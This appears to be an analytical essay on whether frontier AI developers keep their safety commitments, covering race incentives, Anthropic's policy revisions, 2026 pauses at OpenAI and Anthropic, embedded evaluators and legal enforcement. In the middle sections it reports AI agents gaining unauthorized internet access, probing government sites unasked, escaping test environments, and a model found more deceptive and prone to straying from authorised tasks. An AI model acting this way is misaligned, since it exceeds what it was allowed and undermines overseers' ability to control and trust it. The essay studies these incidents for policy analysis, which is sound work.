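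Investors elsewhere have made the same bet. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, in July roughly 40% of the US stock market depended on expectations about AI, and a record one-third of the country's wealth was in the same shares. A company that announced a long pause could therefore expect complaints from far more people than its own investors.

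Financial pressure is a stronger reason to doubt a company's promise to hold back a model than its promise to pause training. A company that has paid for data centres needs customers to use them, but it can serve those customers with models it already has. It could stop training for three months and still earn money, as long as its rivals didn't release something much better in the meantime. But if it held back a finished model that customers were waiting for, it would lose sales immediately.

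Anthropic's stock market listing in November exposes it to this pressure more directly. A private company can explain a delay to a few large investors over several weeks, while a listed company's share price reacts within hours. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its six-week delay, but investors may have assumed that it would soon make up such a short delay. They might respond very differently if Anthropic held back a finished, profitable model for a year.

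A developer's lead over its followers limits how long it can wait. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models. Epoch AI estimated in October that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months. If a developer withholds a dangerous model for a year, people may be able to download a similar one well before the year ends. In the two-team race, halving the lead also halves the leader's safety.

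Followers can shorten the gap further by distillation, though how much this helps is in dispute. Reuters reported in November that, according to one official, US officials saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Distillation makes a lead less secure, which discourages the leader from waiting. But it also makes being first less valuable, because the leader can't keep its advantage for long. In Gan's model of the three labs, the incentive to race disappears if everyone shares every discovery immediately. Distillation falls far short of that, so the leader may still see an advantage worth racing for and feel too insecure to wait.

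Time can also make a promise harder to keep. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a follower that stop making AI more capable while their computing power continues to grow. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. After both have paused for 24 months, it would need fewer than 6, because it would have much more computing power. A leader that paused alone would lose its lead after about a year. The 12 months is an assumption, but the general point is persuasive. The longer a pause lasts, the faster somebody could take advantage of it, and the more nervous everyone will be about continuing.

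A company that promises both to be safe and to stay ahead may be unable to do both. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) examines a limit on monthly risk alongside a limit on delay. In his scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed and competition from a rival limits the delay to 12 months, for a total of 30 months. Even a lab that put all its computing power into safety research would need at least 17.2 months to learn enough to stay within the risk limit. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, that research alone would take more than 30 months, and the lab would have to break one of its promises. Nobody knows how productive safety research will be, so a company that makes both promises should say now which one it would give up.

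Some developers have partly answered that question in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's framework allows the company, under certain conditions, to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. A sensible argument for this is that OpenAI prevents fewer cyberattacks by refusing to help criminals if they can already get that help from another company's model. The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because each additional model that might escape its developer's control adds to the danger, however many others there are.

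A clause like this also changes what rivals can expect. The leader's promise reduced the danger in the two-team race because the follower knew it could win while still taking a lot of care. If the leader may lower its safety as soon as the follower does, the follower can't rely on that, and both move back towards the level of safety they would have chosen without the promise. OpenAI's clause is narrower because it applies only when a rival releases a model, but it still lets the least careful company with a competitive model influence how careful OpenAI has to be.

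### The race to the top

Amodei accepts that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom. But he thinks his strategy of getting rivals to copy Anthropic's safer practices, which he calls the "Race to the Top", is a powerful way to counteract it.

Amodei's evidence comes from recruiting. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and he writes that many joined because of some particular practice. He asks those who accept to tell the companies they turned down about that practice. After a few have done so, he reports, the other companies almost always become much more interested in it. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

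The threat of researchers leaving a company that breaks its word would help with time inconsistency, because the company would have more to lose when it is tempted to break a promise. In the example at the start of this section, the company would keep its promise if it expected to lose more than $5 billion worth of staff and customers by breaking it. AI researchers are scarce enough that a loss this large is possible.

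But Amodei doesn't name the practices or the companies, or say how many rivals adopted them. Mowshowitz likes the recruiting story but points out that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever Anthropic is proud of, so other companies could overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. He thinks the effects are usually good, since the rivals copy something worthwhile. But they might lose interest once they noticed that few people were turning them down over it.

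Mowshowitz's larger objection is that Anthropic's practices aren't good enough to justify speeding up the race. He adds that a company can lead on safety from second place. Amodei agrees this works to some extent, but says the leader has more influence over other companies. The case for staying in front depends on how much influence Anthropic would lose by falling to second, which neither of them estimates.

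Anthropic's commitment to admit embedded evaluators is the best recent example for Amodei's side. Less than three weeks later, on 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for each company to have an independent outside auditor or evaluator, among other controls. Amodei describes these as similar steps. Anthropic's example may have helped, but the White House was also involved, and the Hugging Face accident had alarmed the whole industry.

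However, a company can admit an evaluator without falling behind its competitors. Gan notes that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, and in his model it wouldn't slow the labs down. Anthropic's 14-day wait is harder to copy, because it would delay every new model a rival releases. If OpenAI or Google adopts a similar wait because recruits ask for one, Amodei will have much better evidence than he has now.

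## What developers promised and what they did

Models and simulations of AI races suggest that developers will drop promises that become expensive. Real developers have been making promises about dangerous AI since 2023, so there is now a short record to compare with that prediction. Developers have kept some promises that took effort but lost them little business. Anthropic withdrew its most demanding promise before it had to act on it. Yet in autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped or delayed work when no published rule clearly required them to.

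### Whether there was a strategy to follow

Outsiders can check whether a company followed its strategy for AGI only if the company has published one. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on dangerous AI, searched twice for such strategies as part of an index that grades AI companies. It looked for an explicit account of how each company would keep AGI aligned or under control, and for a number, such as the company's own estimate of how likely its approach was to succeed.

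In July, the Future of Life Institute listed 14 relevant documents from five companies and none from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. In November, it added Alibaba Cloud. No company gave a number in either month. The table gives the institute's other November findings.

| Company | Explicit strategy for controlling AGI | Related material |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None found | Research plans and the Responsible Scaling Policy |
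| OpenAI | None found | Safety principles, security projects and the Preparedness Framework |
| Google DeepMind | None found | A long research agenda and an updated safety framework |
| Meta | None found | A safety framework and a statement about being careful with what it open-sources |
| xAI | None found | A framework with numerical thresholds for a few risks |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | None yet, by its own account | The company said it was developing one |
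| DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud | None found | None found |

The leading developers had published material on the subject, but most of it describes research they hope will succeed. Google DeepMind's long paper of April 2025 doesn't cover superintelligence or strong recursive self-improvement. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, proposed surrounding early AGI with many separate lines of defence and fixing whatever problems they catch. He admits that this approach "largely gives up on" arguments that could make people highly confident in a system's safety. OpenAI announced in 2023 that a new team would build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then disbanded the team in 2024 after its leaders left.

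The lack of published probabilities is easier to excuse. Nobody has an accepted way to calculate the chance that an untested method will control a system that doesn't exist yet, so a figure of "95%" would mostly reflect how confident the company's staff felt. Even a rough figure could be useful, though, because a board that had to endorse a 60% chance of control might find it harder to proceed.

A search for public documents can't distinguish a company with a good private plan from one with no plan. The institute also asked how companies would control AGI, not who would get to use it, so a company could fully meet its criteria and still have no deployment strategy. A search also records only what a company promises on one date. In November 2025 the institute credited Anthropic with a commitment to pause training or deployment if its safeguards fell behind, but Anthropic withdrew that commitment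 three months later.

### Scores for keeping promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, on matters such as testing models before release, protecting their weights and helping people recognise AI-generated content. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into a detailed scoring rubric and applied it to all sixteen signatories, using only the companies' public disclosures.

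OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

A company gets a zero here if it tells the public nothing about how it protects its weights, even if its security is excellent. One with mediocre security gets some credit if it publishes a detailed blog post. Security teams also have a legitimate reason to keep quiet, since a full description of their defenses would help attackers. Wang and colleagues conclude that companies should disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify. Their overall average also includes companies such as Adobe and IBM, which aren't trying to build AGI, so it is a poor guide to the few that are. None of the eight commitments required a company to hold back a dangerous model, so even a perfect score would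 reveal little about whether a company would do that.

The promises made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 come closer to an advance commitment on how to deploy AGI. Sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also agreed that "in the extreme" they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds.

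METR's comparison of safety policies tracks the first of these promises. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, it covered twelve published policies, so at least four of the original sixteen signatories had published none. Only eight of the twelve policies included conditions for halting development, although the companies' second promise in Seoul was neither to develop nor to deploy such models.

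Counting policies is more objective than scoring conduct, but a count doesn't distinguish strict policies from loose ones. Anthropic's policy counted before February 2026 and would still count today. Yet the current version is hard to reconcile with the promise not to develop a model "at all" in the extreme case, because Anthropic no longer promises to stop unilaterally.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

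Anthropic's promises are the easiest to track because the company has kept old versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy online. It issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026.

The first version sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards. Anthropic described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about such models. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic's original statement that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if the company's progress outpaced its ability to follow the safety procedures.

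The policy had its most important test in May 2025. Anthropic introduced the level 3 safeguards for models that were close to the threshold for helping people make chemical or biological weapons, though it couldn't tell whether they had crossed it. To meet that standard, it developed more accurate classifiers, which are programs that check what users ask and what the model answers, and block dangerous material. Anthropic says it did this because of the policy, and reports that the safeguards came at a reasonable cost. It has an obvious reason to praise its own policy, but the classifiers do exist, and some other developers have since introduced similar ones.

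Anthropic also revised the policy that same month. Mowshowitz, reviewing the policy's history, complains that Anthropic changed its requirements somewhat when they became inconvenient.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole structure of its policy with version 3.0, which GovAI calls the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are more ambitious, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It calls its own safety goals "not hard commitments", but promises to grade its progress towards them in public. It also made some commitments that apply only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following the industry recommendations.

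The change matters most for models that can greatly speed up research. Version 3.0 sets a threshold for a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic thinks a developer whose model reaches this threshold should be able to argue strongly that neither a powerful state nor any insider, including the chief executive, could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, systematic alignment tests and an externally reviewed risk report. If it did all of this but still couldn't make the strong argument, it could continue anyway.

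Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but the thresholds turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished. Governments had also moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness.

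Anthropic also doubted that it could build the highest-level safeguards alone. It cited RAND, a research organisation whose top security standard is meant to stop the most capable state attackers. RAND described meeting that standard as "currently not possible". Finally, Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it conceded that this had not happened yet. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

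Ambiguous thresholds are a weak reason to drop a promise to pause. Anthropic had already dealt with ambiguity well in 2025 by acting as if its models had crossed the threshold. The ambiguity did much more to undermine Anthropic's hope of persuading other people.

The lack of adequate safeguards better explains why Anthropic changed its promise to pause. If nobody can build the required protections, a promise to pause until they exist could mean stopping for years while rivals continue. But a promise to pause only matters when the safeguards aren't ready. Anthropic had expected from the start that it might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. It had hoped governments would be helping by the time it needed to meet them, and it changed the promise when they weren't.

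Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and will instead rely on arguments that seem reasonable to Anthropic. In its defence, the company considered keeping the promise and defining the higher levels so loosely that it would always pass, but rejected this because it would undermine the policy's intended spirit. Withdrawing the promise openly was more honest, and it gave critics something clear to object to.

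Still, Anthropic showed that a company can escape an expensive promise without breaking it, by amending it before it applies.

### Holding back in late 2026

Seven months after Anthropic dropped its promise, OpenAI paused work on its most capable models. On 20 September 2026, one of its agents gained unauthorized internet access during training. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its latest models, and any use of them with tools. ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for software developers continued as normal.

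OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September and later said it had run from 20 September to 1 October, so it lasted eleven days and the public didn't know about the first five. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the announcement came hours after the disclosure that OpenAI agents searching federal websites over the summer had done things nobody had asked them to do. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and said it expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

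A written rule may have caused the first few hours of this pause. After the Hugging Face break-in, which also led to its August pause, OpenAI had told staff to stop an activity if they couldn't rule out a breach of a critical security boundary within 30 minutes. If OpenAI considered this boundary critical, the rule required staff to stop the run. But the rule didn't require OpenAI to stop work on all its most capable models for eleven days or specify when work could restart, so the company decided both itself.

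During the pause, OpenAI abandoned the training run in which the breach happened in favour of a new run with more alignment work. The pause also delayed other research. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that slowing down puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage. But OpenAI could keep selling its existing products throughout, which made the pause much cheaper than a product withdrawal of the same length.

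On 28 September, while that pause was in force, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had not met company standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised.

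This is the best example of a developer giving up a product for safety, because the model was close to release and the reported reason was a failed test rather than an accident. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework probably didn't require the decision, because its thresholds concern specific dangerous abilities, and a model can be deceptive without reaching any of them. Jain referred to company standards, so OpenAI seems to have had some expectation that the model didn't meet, but outsiders couldn't have predicted the decision from the published framework.

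OpenAI gave up an October launch because of the decision. It was already selling GPT-6 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so customers waited only weeks for an improved model. The case is encouraging, but it doesn't show that OpenAI would withhold a model for a year if it had no replacement.

### Anthropic's November measures

Anthropic had also responded to safety problems during the summer. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had been moving about 150 product engineers to security work since April and had cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. After reviewing more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had reached real systems outside their test environments. According to 北京商报, it then paused non-essential training.

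Anthropic went further in November, with new measures that Amodei's essay of 30 November presents as voluntary and in line with the laws the company wanted Congress to pass. The largest was a delay to pretraining for its next model, from November to January. Anthropic promised to extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation for the delay. He said Anthropic had "recently decided" to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time, including better protection of the model's weights. He said the delay was not a response to an incident or to any credible concern that one had occurred.

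Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, describes three other measures:

- Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models until its classifiers for detecting misuse improved. Some launches slipped as a result.
- It adopted the 14-day wait for new frontier models.
- Over the previous few months, it had reassigned dozens of technical employees who had been making models more capable, so that they worked on safety and security instead. More than 100 others were now following them, including several of its most senior capability leaders.

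The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic had postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model. The company also reported finding and fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number of fixes is a better sign of useful work than the length of the delay, although it doesn't show how many of the issues were serious.

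Anthropic's published policy didn't clearly require any of this. The pause in releases is the closest to a written promise, because Anthropic had said in version 3.0 that it would maintain or improve its protections against weapons misuse. The policy may have influenced the other measures too. According to Constantin, Anthropic had said only weeks earlier that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Its industry recommendations for that threshold emphasise secure weights and evidence of alignment, and Amodei cited both concerns to explain the delay. Anthropic may therefore have been trying to follow recommendations that it had declined to make binding on itself. Under the old policy, crossing such a threshold without adequate safeguards might well have required a pause.

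Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but Lifland's modelling suggests it would delay dangerous capabilities by only days. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced the delay.

Outsiders also can't tell how much work the delay displaced. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replies that an employee would probably expose a fake pause, since Amodei had announced it so publicly. An employee could easily expose a lie, but might find it harder to show that a real delay had fallen at a quiet time. The transfer of senior staff is more persuasive,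 because Anthropic can't use those people to improve capabilities while they are working on something else.

The 14-day wait has attracted more criticism. Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's September proposal to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour when he ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he writes that the comparison would have been more accurate if the driver had slowed only to 85. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would come between the start of rapid self-improvement and an extremely capable AI. Six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks, which is little if people need years to make such systems safe.

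Amodei describes the 14-day wait as an experiment and says it may grow longer. He calls the measures "first steps" that Anthropic hopes "to formalize over time". They are therefore mostly current practices rather than promises about what Anthropic will do with AGI, and the company could shorten the wait next year without breaking its word.

### What made developers stop

| Measure | Did a published rule require it? | Duration | Known cost |
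|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | An August rule may have required the first stop, but not the full pause | 11 days | One abandoned training run and delayed research |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Probably not; the model fell short of company standards | A later model came out in mid-November | An October launch |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | No | At least six weeks | Possibly part of its lead |
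| Anthropic's pause in general releases | Not clearly, though its policy promised strong misuse protections | Until its classifiers improve | Some later launches |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | No | 14 days for each new frontier model | Slower use of new models in research |
| Anthropic's staff transfers | No | No announced end | Dozens of capability staff, with over 100 more moving |

Developers have mostly stopped work because of accidents, failed tests and executives' judgement, rather than thresholds written years earlier. OpenAI paused work in September after a breach. Anthropic denies that any incident caused its November delay, and there is no evidence that one did. But both its models and OpenAI's had escaped their test environments that summer, and those events probably influenced the decision.

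Written thresholds have led companies to strengthen their safeguards, an effect that a count of pauses would miss. In 2025, Anthropic's policy led it to build better classifiers, and in August 2026, OpenAI's definition of a Critical model led it to tighten security and plan a limited release for Astra. Neither company had to stop for long, because each introduced safeguards that it considered good enough. If a threshold works as its supporters hope, the company prepares early and never needs to pause, so the rarity of pauses is weak evidence against written rules. Anthropic's removal of its rule is stronger evidence, because the company removed it when it doubted that it could prepare in time.

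Accidents can also lead developers to adopt rules. OpenAI wrote its 30-minute rule after one breach, and the rule was in place when the next breach occurred less than two months later.

Executives who decide to slow development can later reverse that decision. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune in September that the temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that he wanted predictable and verifiable pacing across the industry, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". In January, Anthropic itself will have to judge whether its security and alignment meet the higher standard it set for starting pretraining.

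## Whether a promise can be checked and enforced

If Anthropic trains its next model in January without meeting its own standard, the standard will be enforced only if someone notices and penalizes the company. At present, the people who can detect a breach are mostly not the people who can act on it. Evaluators working inside a company can see a lot but can't order it to stop. A state attorney general can sue but sees mainly what the company publishes or reports. Directors can see the evidence and stop a release, but most of them also have duties to investors.

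### Evaluators inside the company

METR had already begun its study of Anthropic's research speed when Amodei promised in September to admit embedded evaluators. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly for analysing the data.

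Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team now had access similar to an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. The six team members use Anthropic's offices, equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate.

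METR soon disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders could hardly have reached that conclusion from the public version of Anthropic's report. A company has most reason to err in its own favour when judging whether a trigger has occurred, so a second opinion on that judgement is valuable even if nobody has to act on it.

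Evaluators can check some promises much more easily than others. To check Anthropic's 14-day wait, METR would need to know when a new model was ready and when researchers first used it to improve another one. Checking whether a model is "safe enough" would require a standard that doesn't exist yet. AI safety researcher Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people who talk about verifying and auditing are "putting the cart before the horse". Companies rarely make claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, so for now evaluators can audit dates and procedures but can only give an opinion on how dangerous a model is.

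OpenAI's arrangement is narrower, though Altman had also promised "employee-like access" in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed to have permission to talk to employees. None could read employees' internal Slack messages.

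Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo is therefore a poor channel for an engineer who wants to report a broken promise quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

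The terms also restrict what evaluators can tell the public.

| Evaluator | Size and length | What it examines | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | About 2.5 full-time staff for eleven weeks; a team of six announced in October | How much AI speeds up research, and Anthropic's risk reports | Anthropic may redact anything non-public; METR may disclose that it did so and whether its findings depended on the missing material |
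| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material; Apollo may use employees' remarks only if OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo can establish the point independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | OpenAI may request redactions; Transluce may publish nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |

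Some secrecy is reasonable. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers, and a detailed public account of how a company doubled its pace of research might well do that. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's statement that OpenAI may not ask for a redaction "simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo may also explain publicly what limited its work, a right that *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls essential. If readers know that evidence is missing, they can trust the conclusion a little less.

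The restriction on what Transluce can publish is harder to defend. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company, but it can't publish results about unreleased models. If Transluce found that such a model could hide its misbehaviour from OpenAI's tests, the public wouldn't find out during the months when OpenAI's staff might be using the model to build the next one. Transluce also wrote that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

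OpenAI has only partly kept its promise to let outsiders check its commitments. Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the pilots, since nobody forced OpenAI to run them, but should also say clearly that they don't meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention the September pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

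### The comparison with bank supervisors

Karpf objected to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors because embedded evaluators have no government power behind them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre shared with some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to step aside if it had to be as independent as the law requires accountants to be.

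Bank supervisors also keep most of their findings secret, but their agency can act on what they find, whereas METR can only publish a redacted report and hope that somebody else acts. Anthropic could also end the arrangement, although doing so just after a damaging report would hurt its reputation, especially among the recruits Amodei says it attracts with its safety practices. This gives embedded evaluators some influence, but they would be far more useful if they reported to somebody with the power to act.

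### Laws that make a company follow its own framework

California's SB 53 gives the state attorney general some power to enforce such promises. As METR quotes it, the law requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A voluntary promise therefore becomes a legal duty once a company puts it in its framework. Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Evidence could come from the incident reports that developers must file, or from employees, whom the law protects if they report a catastrophic danger.

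At its July revenue rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A court could find many violations, and a lawsuit would be embarrassing whatever the fine, but the penalty alone wouldn't stop a company from releasing a valuable model.

The European Union can impose much heavier penalties. Its code of practice is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is compulsory. The European Commission can demand documents and access to a model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover (about eleven days of sales) or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, which would harm the company much more than a fine.

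Authorities have had little time to use either power. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the Commission could begin imposing these fines only in August.

### What OpenAI put in its legal document

Under SB 53, a company largely decides what its framework promises, so it matters which document counts as the framework. OpenAI said that its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, meets the Californian requirement and serves as the public summary required under the European code. In the same announcement, OpenAI (2026) called its older Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. An attorney general investigating whether OpenAI had complied with its framework would start with the newer document.

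| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts as severe | Thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident |
| Dangers | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Also nuclear and radiological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which includes self-improvement |
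| Release | No release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk | Much the same |
| Development | Halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No explicit halt; models with acceptable risk "may be approved for continued development" |
| A rival's unsafe release | OpenAI may relax its safeguards under certain conditions | No such exception |

The legal document is stricter in that it applies to much smaller disasters, covers more kinds of them, and leaves out the exception for a rival's release. OpenAI carried over its High and Critical thresholds for cybersecurity and biological weapons almost word for word, as the second and third of three tiers.

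But OpenAI left out the explicit promise to halt development, the commitment that could hurt the company most. It also left out its clearest measure of self-improvement, which was whether a model lets the company make a generation's progress in a fifth of the usual time. The nearest equivalent is whether a model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and can work alone for long periods. OpenAI says it "may" seek advice from outside experts, which doesn't commit it to doing so. The Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer rival is also missing.

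SB 53 might still cover promises outside the framework, because it also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. But such a case would be harder to win. If the promise to halt were in the framework, the attorney general would only have to show that OpenAI didn't halt. Since it isn't, the attorney general would have to show that OpenAI had misled people about it, and the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

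This gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose one company promises in its framework to halt training at a certain threshold, another promises to take appropriate measures, and both keep training past the threshold. Only the first has clearly broken the law, so a company lawyer who saw both drafts beforehand would recommend the second. OpenAI's two documents are consistent with such caution, since the company kept its promise to halt but put it in the document with less legal force. They also fit OpenAI's own explanation that the legal document covers what the law requires and the other describes methods that change as research advances.

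A law that punishes only broken promises is easiest on a company that makes very few, but legislators can limit this problem by specifying what a framework must contain. The European code requires measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, so a company can't comply by listing only thresholds its model has already passed. The proposed federal laws would go further by letting officials decide some of what a developer must do.

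### Treating a broken promise as deception

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without any law about AI. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry, begun that summer, into possible consumer protection violations. The FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

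The FTC can therefore obtain evidence that a company would never publish. It usually responds to a first deception with an order, and the company faces large fines if it violates that order. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 privacy order. A similar order could turn an AI company's safety statements into obligations that last for years.

The FTC could challenge some statements much more easily than others. "We test every model before release" is either true or false, and a customer might rely on it. Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely is a prediction about the company's own future judgement, and the FTC would probably have to show that Anthropic never meant it. A company that openly changes its policy, as Anthropic did in February, is harder to accuse of deceiving anyone afterwards.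 A promise about internal use of an unreleased model is also harder to challenge, because the FTC protects consumers and no customer has bought the model.

### Boards and trusts

A company's own structure can give the power to stop a release to people closer to the evidence. The attorneys general of California and Delaware helped shape OpenAI's structure. In October 2025, they agreed not to oppose its restructuring after it accepted twenty conditions. Not For Private Gain, a group that had criticised the original plan, describes the main ones in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of the company, which is now a public benefit corporation. On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.

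The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it. Its chair can't also sit on the company's board. If the committee let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons, the attorneys general could intervene. The company's executives brief them at least once a quarter.

On paper, the committee has more power than any embedded evaluator. It can see the evidence, including Transluce's unredacted findings, and it can stop a product. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it has ever stopped one, because OpenAI described its pauses and its shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra as company decisions.

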